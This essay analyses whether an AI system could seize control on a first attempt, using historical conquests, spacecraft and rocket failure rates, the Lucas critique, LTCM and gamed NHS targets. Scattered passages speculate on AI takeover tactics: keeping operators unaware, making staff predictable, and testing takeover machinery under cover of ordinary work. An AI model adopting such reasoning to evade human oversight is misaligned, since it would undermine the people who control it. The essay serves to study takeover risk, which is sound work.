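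A subtler version of this view holds that chaos helps the planner. If tiny differences grow into large ones, someone who knew a chaotic system well enough could steer it with tiny pushes. But if differences grow fivefold with each bounce, choosing the outcome one bounce further ahead requires knowledge five times as precise, so in practice the planner has to keep measuring and pushing. People can prevent this by cutting off contact. For example, a few weeks away from a persuasive chatbot may be enough to undo much of its influence on someone.

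Unlike pendulums, people also resist attempts to control them. Defenders who see changes in their own organisation sooner than the attacker does can counteract small interventions even if they are less clever. They can also make some choices at random, so the attacker cannot predict those choices.

A more basic problem is that the motor works only because it already holds the pivot, just as a government that enforces a curfew already has police. The argument therefore does much more to explain how a system that had taken over might keep its power than how it would gain that power. An intermediate case complicates this objection. A company that lets an AI system run its schedules, payments and internal messages has handed over some control without the system seizing it, and the system could use that control to make the staff more predictable before doing anything they would object to.

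### Correcting mistakes on the way

Most people who worry about takeover think a system would only have to be better than people at the things that matter, and could correct its mistakes as it went instead of following a perfect plan. Whether this would work depends largely on how many of its moves are *recoverable steps*, meaning that the system could fix a failure and continue with the plan. If nobody answers a phishing email, the system can send another, but it probably could not recover from a failed open attempt to seize a military base.

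Sceptics reply that corrections and experiments take time, and that people may notice. In one forum exchange, a defender of the takeover view asked what good a few extra months would do if nobody was watching properly, and added that societies often fail to respond sensibly to serious threats, as they did with covid. He also thought that a visible, premature attempt would require a system in a narrow range of ability, clever enough to want to take over but not to see that it would fail. Another participant objected that Yudkowsky has predicted that everyone would die "shortly" after someone builds a too-powerful AI, and that such speed requires a plan that needs hardly any correction. The defender answered that Yudkowsky has explicitly said his view does not depend on this. If so, a slower takeover is easier to believe, but it also gives people more chances to intervene.

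Yudkowsky and Soares concede that experiments would slow an AI down. They compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop would remain, so the whole trip would be only two and a half times faster. But they argue that a fast thinker would also shorten the experiments, which correspond to the hour in the shop. It could find the answer in old data, run many quick and unreliable tests at once, combine several tests and separate the results afterwards, or build better equipment. It might, for example, order a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory one by one. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods, and which mapped most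 of the genome in its last two years.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the example of general relativity. Astronomers first confirmed the theory on new data in 1919 by measuring the bending of starlight during an eclipse, but careful thinkers could already have accepted it because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Yudkowsky and Soares say the test took eight years to come. That count must begin in 1911, when Einstein first calculated how much the Sun would bend starlight and got half the correct figure. He corrected it in 1915 by finishing the theory, without waiting for an eclipse. The example supports their claim that thought can replace a test, but it also shows that one of the best physicists in history got an important number badly wrong before anyone had tested it.

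Mercury had moved in the same way for as long as astronomers had watched it, so the old data did contain the answer. There are no old data on how people behave when an AI system tries to take over, and the way people respond would change while the system was collecting some. People who had stopped one approach would also be on guard against the next, so this argument is stronger if people recognise fewer of the system's failures as takeover attempts.

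### A few hundred men against an empire

Some writers cite history as evidence that a small force can take over a large society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred men, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom, used better ships and guns to force trading terms on much larger states around the Indian Ocean. These writers argue that the Spaniards and the Aztecs were equally intelligent, so if modest advantages in weapons and organisation were enough, an AI system with a far larger advantage should do at least as well.

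*Predictions questions about conquistadors*, which makes predictions about the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and then checks them, reports the surprising finding that the Aztecs had extremely good intelligence about Cortés from the moment he arrived in their territory. But they didn't know what the Spaniards could do. They didn't know about fighting at night, didn't see the value of pikes against cavalry, and underestimated cannon and boats until they had seen them in action. This should worry anyone who relies on monitoring, because defenders can watch an attacker closely and still not understand what they see.

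But the short version of the story leaves out most of what made the conquests possible. Thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other peoples who hated Aztec rule fought beside the Spaniards, and greatly outnumbered them in the final siege. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war. In Peru, disease had already weakened the population, and Atahualpa had just fought a civil war against his brother. An AI system might also find allies and might look for a society in crisis, but the smallpox epidemic was luck that Cortés had not planned for.

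The conquests were not really first attempts either. Spaniards had spent more than 25 years taking over Caribbean islands, where Cortés had lived for about 15. Two expeditions had explored the Mexican coast in the two years before his. Pizarro had made two earlier voyages down the Pacific coast, and when he seized Atahualpa he was repeating what Cortés had done to the Aztec ruler Moctezuma. The tactic worked again because the Incas had apparently not heard about Moctezuma's capture, whereas people today would hear about such an event within hours.

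Cortés's plan also failed badly before he succeeded. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed many of his men, and he survived because his allies in Tlaxcala took him in. His recovery is good evidence for the argument from course correction, but it depended on having a refuge the Aztecs could not reach. Other expeditions never recovered. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of those who went inland with him are known to have survived. A list of famous conquerors is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because it leaves out men like Narváez, whose failures are easily forgotten.

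An AI takeover might involve a large force rather than a small one. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that even AI systems no cleverer than humans could defeat us if there were enough of them, because they could quickly rival human civilisation in population and resources. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. An AI force of that size would not need to predict anyone unusually well. It could survive failures that would have ended Cortés's expedition, and try many approaches at once. But the AI systems would run on computers that people own, supply with electricity and can switch off, so they would have to keep those people cooperative, or at least unaware, until they no longer needed them.

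## How often physical projects work the first time

A takeover plan that relied on machines instead of people would depend mainly on physical laws, which physicists know extremely well. If knowing those laws were enough to succeed on the first try, an AI system that kept people out of its plan would have little need to practise. Engineers have made many first attempts and usually investigate the failures, so we can check whether that knowledge has been enough for them.

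### Machines that worked without a full trial

On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima without ever having exploded one of that design. The scientists at Los Alamos thought this "gun-type" design was simple enough to trust, and they had no enriched uranium to spare for a test. They had less confidence in their other design, implosion, so they tested it in the New Mexico desert in July before an American crew dropped an implosion bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Both bombs worked as designed, and together they killed more than a hundred thousand people.

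The same scientists, using the same physics, judged that one design needed a full test and the gun-type bomb did not. The need for a test therefore depended not only on knowing the physical laws but also on how many things had to go right and how precisely. The gun-type bomb needed few things to go right, without much precision, and its designers would have counted even a much smaller explosion as a success.

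In 2012 NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars with a method nobody had used before. The rover was too heavy for the airbags that had protected earlier ones, so a hovering platform with rocket engines lowered it to the ground on cables. Engineers could not try the whole landing on Earth, which has stronger gravity and much thicker air than Mars, but they tested the parachute in a wind tunnel and the landing radar on aircraft. The method worked, and NASA used it again for the Perseverance rover in 2021.

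The James Webb Space Telescope had a more intricate task. It was too big for its rocket, so it was launched folded in December 2021 and had to unfold in space. Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021) quotes Thomas Zurbuchen, then NASA's head of science, as saying this would take about 50 deployments over about three weeks. They included 344 "single point failures", steps that each had to work for the mission to succeed, which he said was three times as many as in a Mars landing. *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms* (Kalia, Evans and colleagues, 2022) reports that all the mechanisms worked.

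### What 344 steps demand

If each of *n* steps works with probability *p*, and the steps fail independently of one another, then all of them work with probability *p*ⁿ. For 344 steps this gives:

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all 344 work |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 71% |
| 99.99% | 97% |

A telescope that depended on 344 parts, each of which fails once in a hundred uses, would almost certainly fail. For even a 50% chance of success, each part would have to work about 99.8% of the time.

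Trials alone can hardly show that a part is reliable enough. To be 95% confident that a part fails less than once in 10,000 uses, engineers would need about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure. Known physical laws can help them estimate the failure rate without running that many trials. Webb had 178 release devices, each holding something in place until an electric current melted a wire. Kalia and colleagues explain that engineers simulated small variations in the current and in the wire's thickness to work out how often the wire would fail to melt. They concluded that a device would fire 99.96% of the time, which was considerably worse than the supplier had claimed.

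The analysis of the wire's physics did not cover mistakes in assembly. In late 2019 one of the devices failed during testing, and the supplier redesigned it. The engineers also reviewed the assembly step by step, using factory records to estimate how often workers would introduce a defect and how often inspectors would miss it. Using cautious assumptions, they estimated each device's reliability at 99.94% to 99.96%. At that reliability, the chance that all 178 would work is only 90% to 93%.

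Engineers usually reduce this kind of risk with backups. If either of two independent devices can complete a step, and each works 99% of the time, both will fail only once in 10,000 tries. A machine with 344 such steps would succeed 97% of the time, compared with 3% without the backups. Webb's mirrors had some backups, but the engineers could not fit them into its sunshield, a folded sheet the size of a tennis court.

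Backups help much less when one cause can disable both devices. If a tenth of each device's failures come from such a shared cause, the chance of getting through all 344 steps falls from 97% to about 69%. Kalia and colleagues warn that reliability calculations do not fully account for shared causes, poor workmanship or the ways parts interact. The Webb team dealt with these problems partly by checking everything again, with about 600 inspection points at the launch site.

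The Webb telescope worked the first time largely because engineers had spent years testing its parts and fixing what went wrong. They couldn't test the entire observatory under realistic conditions because no facility was large enough, according to *One Shot to Do the Impossible* by Northrop Grumman, the company that built the telescope. But tests of the parts found real faults, such as dozens of screws that came loose from the sunshield during vibration tests. A 2018 review found that human errors had cost the project $600 million and delayed it by 18 months. Some problems could also be fixed in space. National Geographic's *Relief as NASA’s most powerful space telescope finishes risky unfolding* reports that the team worked on several small ones early in the flight, such as motors that ran warmer than expected.

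### Failures under known laws

Mars Observer also failed despite good physics and experienced engineers. NASA launched the probe in September 1992 and lost contact on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. According to NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993), investigators considered about 60 possible explanations. They had no data from the crucial minutes because the flight rules required the probe to turn off its transmitter while it pressurised its fuel tanks. They thought that oxidiser had most probably leaked through valves during the eleven-month flight, mixed with fuel in the pipes and wrecked part of the propulsion system. Tests supported this explanation but did not prove it.

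Known chemistry was enough to foresee such a leak. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the designers had meant the valves to work for five days near Earth. The valves had to hold for eleven months in colder conditions, because in February 1992 managers decided to leave the tanks unpressurised until the probe neared Mars. They had heard that other spacecraft ran into trouble by pressurising early, so a precaution against one known problem probably exposed the mission to another. A part's past success is weaker evidence that it will work when it is used for something different, and the board criticised NASA more broadly for relying too much on equipment and procedures from satellites with fundamentally different missions.

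Viking 1, by contrast, succeeded on its first attempt. It landed on Mars in July 1976 and was still working six years later, when its batteries had begun to wear out. Mudgway (1983) reports in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* that in November 1982 controllers sent the lander new instructions for charging the batteries, which overwrote the data that kept its antenna pointing at Earth. One of its two receivers had already failed and the other was connected only to that antenna, so the controllers could not easily send a correction, and they gave up after four months of trying.

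In January 1982, the controllers had prepared for a loss of contact by programming the lander to start transmitting by itself if about two months passed without a signal from Earth. This would have helped if the second receiver had broken, but the transmission would have used the same antenna, which now pointed the wrong way. Nobody had planned for a single fault that would disable both the main system and the backup. Controllers could normally repair the lander from Earth, but they couldn't reverse this update because it had damaged the link they needed to do so.

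Physicists can also know the laws but leave something important out of the model. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as roughly five to six. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The designers had wrongly assumed that part of the fuel would contribute little, so they left out an important reaction. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

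Castle Bravo succeeded if the aim was only to show that the device would explode, but it failed badly if the aim included limiting the damage. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, so an error in physics led people to restrict later tests. An explosion more than twice the expected size would be a problem for a planner who needed to avoid attention.

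Organisations add their own errors. SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* records that Mars Climate Orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere because of a navigation error. One team had supplied figures in imperial units and another had treated them as metric. Many copies of one AI system might avoid such misunderstandings, but they would tend to share the same blind spots, so they would be poor backups for one another.

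### Counting maiden flights

Famous cases cannot give a success rate, because writers choose them to make a point. New rockets are more useful, since there have been dozens of them and several people have kept count. In March 2025 the German rocket Spectrum shut down about 30 seconds into its first flight and fell into the sea. *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, by the launch-tracking company Slingshot, compares that flight with the early flights of other new rockets since 2010.

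| Flight | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| Second | 7 of 26 | 27% |
| Third | 1 of 18 | 6% |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 | 15% |
| Fifth | 0 of 12 | 0% |

Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* reports eight failures in 259 orbital launch attempts in 2024, or about 3%. The count of maiden flights is strict, since it treats the first Ariane 6 as a failure even though it reached orbit and released several satellites. The failure rate also fell partly because some makers gave up after one bad flight, but makers learned too. Of the 18 rockets that failed the first time, 13 had flown again, and eight of those second flights succeeded.

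The industry as a whole has not improved much at first flights. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) reported that brand-new rockets had failed half the time since 1990 and suggested that first flights were becoming more reliable, but the later failure rate of 45% is only slightly lower. Each new rocket is an untested combination of parts, and many come from companies that have never reached orbit.

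Other counts differ mainly because they include different rockets. An older analysis in The Space Review found that 33% of first launches by experienced companies failed, compared with 73% for newcomers. Another article there, written after SpaceX's first rocket crashed in 2006, counted 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures among the first orbital attempts of each family of rockets. According to a reply in the same publication, this count mixed rockets built from scratch with rockets derived from older vehicles.

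*Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) reports the lowest failure rate, about 10% (15 failures in 151 first and second flights), but it counts only flights by experienced developers and includes modified versions of existing rockets. First attempts evidently fail less often when most of the machine is not new.

Cross and Vesely also explain why engineers' forecasts for new rockets have been too optimistic. The usual risk models describe a mature rocket, whose earlier flights have exposed most of its design errors. They leave out faults that remain because engineers can do only limited testing of the entire system before it flies. For a hypothetical new rocket, Cross and Vesely estimate about a 1 in 7 chance of failure on the first flight, falling to about 1 in 75 after ten flights without a failure. The laws of physics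 don't change between flights, so the whole improvement comes from flying the rocket and correcting what goes wrong.

These rates do not show how well engineers could do with only one chance. A company that can build another rocket may sensibly launch early and learn from a failure. The head of Spectrum's maker called its brief flight "a great success", which makes sense only if the flight was partly a test. NASA was not going to build a second Webb, so it checked far more before launch. An AI system with a single chance would have good reason to prepare as carefully. But Webb took about 20 years and $10 billion, and its engineers did not have to hide what they were building.

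### Attempting only what should already work

Yudkowsky (2026) uses some of the same cases in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* to argue that humans will get only one real chance to align an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning to give it aims that are safe for people. The essay does not address whether an AI system's own plans would work the first time.

Yudkowsky calls a project one-shot if a bad enough failure would end it, even if people can correct many smaller failures along the way. A shoe company can redesign its shoes many times but usually has one chance to survive as a business. His military example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion of 1940. He accepts that preparation helps with such projects but says they remain one-shot, just as an aeroplane held up by its wings still has weight.

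Yudkowsky treats Mars Observer as a case where people had nearly every advantage. NASA had learned from earlier probes and tested this one under conditions meant to resemble space. Its engineers knew the relevant physical laws exactly, understood the machinery well and had thought hard about what might go wrong. The probe failed anyway. Yudkowsky says it exploded when its engine restarted, but NASA lost contact earlier, while the probe was pressurising its tanks, and NASA's board never proved that there was an explosion. This correction does not affect his point. However, one lost probe shows only that these advantages do not guarantee success. Curiosity and Webb had the same advantages, and both worked.

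Yudkowsky thinks engineers sometimes succeed because they are good at recognising which projects are easy enough to attempt. In his account, they start with an idea that well-understood science implies should work unless something surprising happens, then put enormous effort into preventing surprises. If someone asked aerospace engineers to build a contagious virus that safely stopped people ageing, their careful methods would not help, because nobody has a good enough theory of what the finished virus would be. He thinks aligning a superintelligence with present methods is even further out of reach.

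The decision at Los Alamos to test one design and not the other fits this account well. If the same rule applied to an AI system planning a takeover, the AI would need a theory that already implied its plan should work. It might have such a theory for rockets and power stations, but less often for new chemistry and biology, where even exact laws can require calculations that nobody can finish. A theory that predicts the behaviour of a whole society would be much harder to obtain.

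Such a system would have to outplay its opponents, as in chess, and its machinery would also have to work. If its secret factory never started up, it would gain nothing from its opponents being slow or confused. A takeover that relied on new technology to avoid dealing with people would therefore take on more of the risks that ended Mars Observer.

### How close the practice has to be

Other writers on AI risk respond to arguments about having only one chance by pointing out that people sometimes get complicated technical things right the first time, as with the Moon landing. They say NASA succeeded because it could practise in lower-stakes situations that were similar enough to the real one, and learn enough from them to be reasonably confident. On this view, having only one chance is a separate problem from being unable to practise for it.

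NASA practised extensively before landing people on the Moon. Robotic Surveyor probes landed there from 1966 onwards and showed that the surface would bear a lander's weight. NASA flew a lander in Earth orbit without a crew in 1968 and with a crew in March 1969. In May, the crew of Apollo 10 took another to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. In one ground simulation shortly before the landing, controllers called off a descent because of a computer alarm when they could have continued, so they drew up a list of how to respond to each alarm. When similar alarms sounded during the real descent in July, they knew it was safe to carry on.

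But engineers have to judge in advance whether their practice is similar enough to the real attempt, and they can be wrong. NASA knew that Apollo 10 left out only the last stage of the descent and the landing. The makers of Mars Observer believed that experience with satellites near Earth would carry over to an eleven-month flight, but for one set of valves it probably didn't.

Yudkowsky thinks that experience with weaker AI systems will carry over badly to a superintelligence. People can safely experiment only on systems that could not take over if they tried, and a system that could take over may recognise that its situation has changed. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. A commenter on his essay replied that the real disagreement is about how much will carry over, which the essay's arguments cannot establish. The reply is fair,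 because some of the practice for space missions carried over almost perfectly and some did not.

An AI system could test the machinery for a takeover piece by piece, as NASA tested the Webb telescope, perhaps as part of ordinary commercial work. But the parts would still have to work together for the first time during the attempt. If the machinery were about as hard to get right as a new rocket, human experience would suggest a failure rate between 10% and 45%, even if nobody tried to stop it.

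A system that was a much better engineer than any human should improve on that rate, because people already had information that could have prevented several of these failures. Comparing the valves' intended use with the flight plan could have led someone to question Mars Observer's design, and checking where the new instructions would go in Viking 1's memory could have saved the lander. Such a system would have had less of an advantage with Castle Bravo, because the designers were missing a fact about how their fuel behaved, and faster thinking would not have revealed it without a better experiment.

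## How markets and bureaucracies change under a plan

Rocket makers improve with each flight because the laws of physics stay the same between flights. But when a government bases a policy on a study of how people behave, that behavior may change as people protect their own money or jobs under the new conditions, even if none of them want the policy to fail.

### Why a regularity fails when a policy relies on it

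In the 1960s many economists thought governments could buy lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because in past data one had tended to fall when the other rose. *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a 1976 paper by the American economist Robert Lucas, explains why the data could not support such a policy. Economists at the time described the economy with an equation of the form

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ)

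where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is the policy, *ε* is random shocks and *θ* is a set of numbers that describe how people behave, such as how much of any extra income they spend. They estimated *θ* from past data, then compared policies by changing *x* and leaving *θ* alone. The argument against doing this, now called the Lucas critique, goes as follows:

1. The numbers in *θ* summarise the decisions of people who are trying to do well for themselves, given what they expect.
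2. What they expect depends on the policy in force.
3. Therefore a change of policy will change *θ*, and the old equation will describe people who no longer behave that way.

In Lucas's model of inflation, a supplier sees the price of its own product rise but cannot tell whether customers want more of it or all prices are going up, so it produces a little more in case demand has risen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inflation averages 2% and past data show reliably higher output in years when it reaches 4%. If the government then holds inflation at 4% every year, suppliers come to expect that rate, the price rises no longer mislead them, and the extra output disappears.

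Surprises also have less effect when they are frequent. In the model, suppliers treat a fraction *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) of any unexpected price rise as real demand, where *τ*² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and *σ*² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. The fraction is a half when the two variances are equal, and it falls to a quarter if an erratic government then triples *σ*².

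People's reactions can also make a policy more powerful than expected. A firm that expects an investment tax credit to end soon will hurry to buy equipment while it lasts, but economists had estimated the effect of these credits as if they were all permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that was typically absent for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect predicted by the standard method.

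Lucas accepted that economists could forecast well in the short term. They kept adjusting their equations to fit the latest figures, and he expected their short-term forecasts to improve further. But he argued that this success was no evidence about what would happen under a new policy. The same would be true of an AI system that had learned to predict people from their messages and purchases. Even if it predicted them very well on ordinary days, it could infer little from that about how they would behave once it began to take control.

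Lucas proposed estimating how *θ* itself varies with the policy, which amounts to drawing up a response map. He thought economists could do this only for policies that people understood, because otherwise nobody could know what they expected. Policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must therefore take them "into their confidence". An AI system planning a takeover could hardly do that. Secrecy would stop people from adjusting to the plan in advance, but by his argument it would also make their eventual response harder to forecast.

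The critique gives a reason to distrust old data about people under a new policy, but evidence is needed to establish how far *θ* will move in a particular case and how large the error will be. People who act from habit will change less than the careful planners in Lucas's models, and many economists thought the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had other causes.

The British economist Charles Goodhart made a related point in 1975 about attempts to control the money supply. According to Goodhart's law, which Takeda and Ueda quote in its original form, a pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that the money in certain kinds of account rises and falls with total spending, so it limits the growth of those accounts. Banks and their customers then move money into similar arrangements that the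 central bank does not count. The official figure falls as intended, but spending continues much as before.

In recollections reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a "throwaway line". He had expected some monetary relationships to weaken in 1973–74 because of the oil shock and the property crash, but was struck that the ones officials had chosen as targets broke down most. That fits his law, but luck could also explain it. Officials presumably chose the measures that had tracked the economy best, and part of any outstanding record is luck, so those measures would tend to do worse afterwards even if nobody reacted to them. Separating luck from reaction would require data on many relationships and the date on which people learned of each.

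### What happens to a published pattern

Academics have published many studies reporting that some feature of a company, such as its recent share price or its debts, predicts how well its shares will do. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff collected 97 of these predictors from 80 studies. For most of them, they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares predicted to do best and betting against the fifth predicted to do worst. They then compared these returns across three periods.

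| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.58% |
| After those years but before publication | 0.40% |
| After publication | 0.26% |

Compared with the period the original study covered, the average predictor's return was 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Few investors had read the study before it was published, so the first drop mostly reflects luck in the original data and the researchers' habit of reporting whatever worked. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. They treat this as a minimum because some investors probably saw a draft before publication.

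Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which might have reduced the returns even if no investor had read the studies. But when the two researchers compared predictors within the same month, which removes any general trend, returns were still 53% lower after publication. Trading volume in the shares concerned also rose. The returns held up better where the shares were risky or expensive to trade, as one would expect if investors were acting on the studies except where risk or expense deterred them.

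The reaction was slow and partial. Publication made little further difference for two years, and the largest drops came in the third and fourth years, though estimates for single years are rough. On average, more than 40% of the original return remained. A planner who has found a pattern in other people's behaviour can therefore expect to keep using it for some time, especially if nobody publishes it.

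### A fund whose rivals held the same positions

A trader can choose not to publish a pattern, but other traders can still see some of the trades based on it. The bond trader John Meriwether and his colleagues started Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1994. It was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy people. Its partners included Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, who shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 1997.

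The fund looked for pairs of assets whose prices ought to move together. Royal Dutch and Shell, for example, divided the income of a single group in a fixed ratio, yet in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than that ratio implied. LTCM bet that the gap would close. Such gaps are small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the bets worthwhile. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, puts the fund's assets at over $125 billion in August 1998, more than 25 times the capital it had held in January.

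Donald MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, a sociologist's account, rejects the popular story that the partners trusted their models blindly. Over five years the returns on their positions had hardly moved together, with correlations of 0.1 or less, but the partners assumed 0.3 to be safe. Their model implied that the fund's value would vary by 14.5% a year, but it varied by only 11%.

MacKenzie argues that LTCM's trouble came mainly from imitation. Traders at banks and other funds guessed LTCM's positions from its trades, or found the same opportunities themselves, until together they held nearly the same portfolio. In July 1998 the new owner of the investment bank Salomon Brothers closed its American arbitrage desk and sold the desk's positions quickly, which moved prices against everyone who held similar ones. On 17 August Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and investors rushed into safer assets.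 Funds that had lost money in Russia sold other holdings to raise cash. Bank managers told traders who had reached their loss limits to sell too, and each sale added to the losses of those who had not sold. LTCM's partners had expected wider price gaps to attract buyers, but in August the losses from those gaps made people sell.

Positions that were linked only by having the same owners now fell together, and correlations rose to about 0.7. For *n* equal positions with correlation *ρ*, the portfolio's variance is proportional to (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. With twenty positions, a rise in *ρ* from 0.1 to 0.7 makes the portfolio's typical swing 2.2 times as large. The partners' cautious figure of 0.3 would have allowed for only part of that increase. The individual positions were also moving much more than usual.

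On 21 August LTCM lost $550 million. Its capital fell from $4.1 billion at the end of July to $2.3 billion at the end of August. On 2 September Meriwether faxed the news to his investors, and Merton recalled that the letter was on the internet five minutes later. Banks that had contracts with LTCM now expected it to fail, so they valued those contracts at prices that assumed it would and demanded more collateral to match. This cost the fund about $1 billion on one type of contract alone. On 23 September fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund.

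The President's Working Group on Financial Markets put more emphasis on borrowing and the general rush to safety, although it too concluded that LTCM's models had underestimated the effect of the fund's own positions. MacKenzie relies heavily on interviews with the partners and their competitors, and the partners had reason to prefer an account in which other people's selling ruined them. But the fund also owned a few "hurricane bonds", whose value depends on storm damage, and their price fell 20% on the day of the fax even though hurricanes had not become more likely. That drop is hard to explain without some reaction to LTCM itself.

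LTCM correctly bet that the price gap between Royal Dutch and Shell would close. The gap widened to more than 17% during the crisis and had closed by the spring of 2001, long after the partners had lost control of the fund. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it is easier to predict where a very capable system will end up than how it will get there. LTCM's partners predicted the endpoint correctly but lost because other people were able to cut off their money along the way. A system that predicted outcomes better than anyone would still have to survive until they happened.

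### Ambulances that arrived in under eight minutes

Officials in a bureaucracy react to the superiors who judge them, and rarely to a market price. In the early 2000s the British government rated each hospital and ambulance trust in England from zero to three stars, based largely on whether it met central targets. Managers of zero-star trusts could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

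One target required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Reported performance improved sharply, but in some ambulance trusts a suspiciously large number of recorded times fell just under eight minutes and very few just over. Inspectors found evidence that about a third of trusts had "corrected" their times. Trusts also differed in when they started the clock and which calls they counted as life-threatening, so a manager could improve the figures without getting ambulances to patients any sooner.

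The spread of recorded times gives some idea of how much of the improvement was real. Stationing crews closer to patients should make arrivals faster across the whole range, while altering the records shifts times from just above eight minutes to just below. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trust would normally record about 90 arrivals in the eighth minute and 90 in the ninth, but its records contain 150 and 30. Staff have probably altered the times of about 60 calls. The method misses subtler changes, such as putting a difficult call in a less urgent category.

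Much of the improvement seems to have been real. The share of patients who stayed in accident and emergency departments longer than the government's target of four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by the spring of 2004. Waiting lists for operations shortened much more in England than in Wales and Scotland, which had no star ratings. But some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside so that the four hours would start later. Bristol Eye Hospital met a target for new patients by cancelling or delaying follow-up appointments, and a consultant there estimated that at least 25 people lost some of their sight as a result. Bevan and Hood could not work out how much of the improvement was gaming, because nobody had systematically audited the figures.

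Most of the people who altered the records presumably wanted to keep their jobs. They were not trying to bring down the policy, and it still achieved a good part of what ministers wanted. Their gaming did more damage to ministers' knowledge of what was happening than to the policy itself. An AI system that gave orders through a bureaucracy would face the same difficulty, since officials who feared it would have strong reason to report success. It could check their reports against cameras and payment records more easily than ministers could, but only where the equipment already existed and the officials did not control it.

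### An auction format that worked the first time

The United States began auctioning licences to use radio frequencies in July 1994, in a format that no government had used before. The economists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, and separately Preston McAfee, had proposed selling all the licences at the same time over many rounds, until nobody wanted to raise a bid on any of them. The first sale, of ten nationwide licences for paging services, took five days and raised about $617 million. A larger sale of mobile phone licences, which ended the following March, raised about $7 billion. The bidders were well-advised companies looking for any advantage, so the auctions are evidence that a new plan can work on people who react.

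Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, helped the designers see what could go wrong. A company that wants licences for two neighbouring regions will hesitate to bid high on one before it knows the price of the other, so the designers auctioned them at the same time. Every bidder would also prefer to wait and watch the others. Milgrom and Wilson therefore proposed an "activity rule", under which a company that held back early could not bid for as much later. But nobody could solve the whole game, so the designers could not use theory to predict what the bidders would do.

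Earlier auctions abroad had revealed problems that theorists could miss. In 1990 New Zealand sold licences by a method that economists admired, in which the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid. One company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, because it had almost no competition and the government had set no minimum price. The American designers could learn from this failure. Charles Plott and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology also tested the rules and software for them in laboratory trials with paid volunteers. The paging sale was small enough to serve as a rehearsal for the larger one.

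The Federal Communications Commission, which ran the auctions, also had legal power over the bidders. It defined the licences, demanded deposits, fined bidders who withdrew and could exclude anyone who broke the rules. Companies could react only in the ways it allowed. Nobody can say exactly how much of the success came from this power and how much from theory and laboratory trials, but the theory and trials were useful largely because the real bidders had to follow the rules the economists had studied. An AI system planning a takeover would not usually have this power, though it might have some if a company had already put it in charge of a marketplace or a pay scheme.

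Even so, the bidders found moves the designers had overlooked. In an auction that began in 1996, some companies used the last digits of their bids to send messages. One bidder ended a bid in 378, the number of a disputed market, to warn a rival to leave that market alone or face competition elsewhere. The commission then made bidders choose from preset amounts. It could fix the format because it still wrote the rules and would hold more auctions.

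### Minutes and years

These reactions happened at very different speeds.

| Reaction | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Futures traders buy just ahead of LTCM's broker | 1–2 minutes |
| The price of hurricane bonds falls after Meriwether's fax | Within a day |
| Other funds and banks sell after Russia's default | Days to weeks |
| Companies learn to send messages through their bids | About two years |
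| Returns on published predictors fall furthest | Three to four years after publication |

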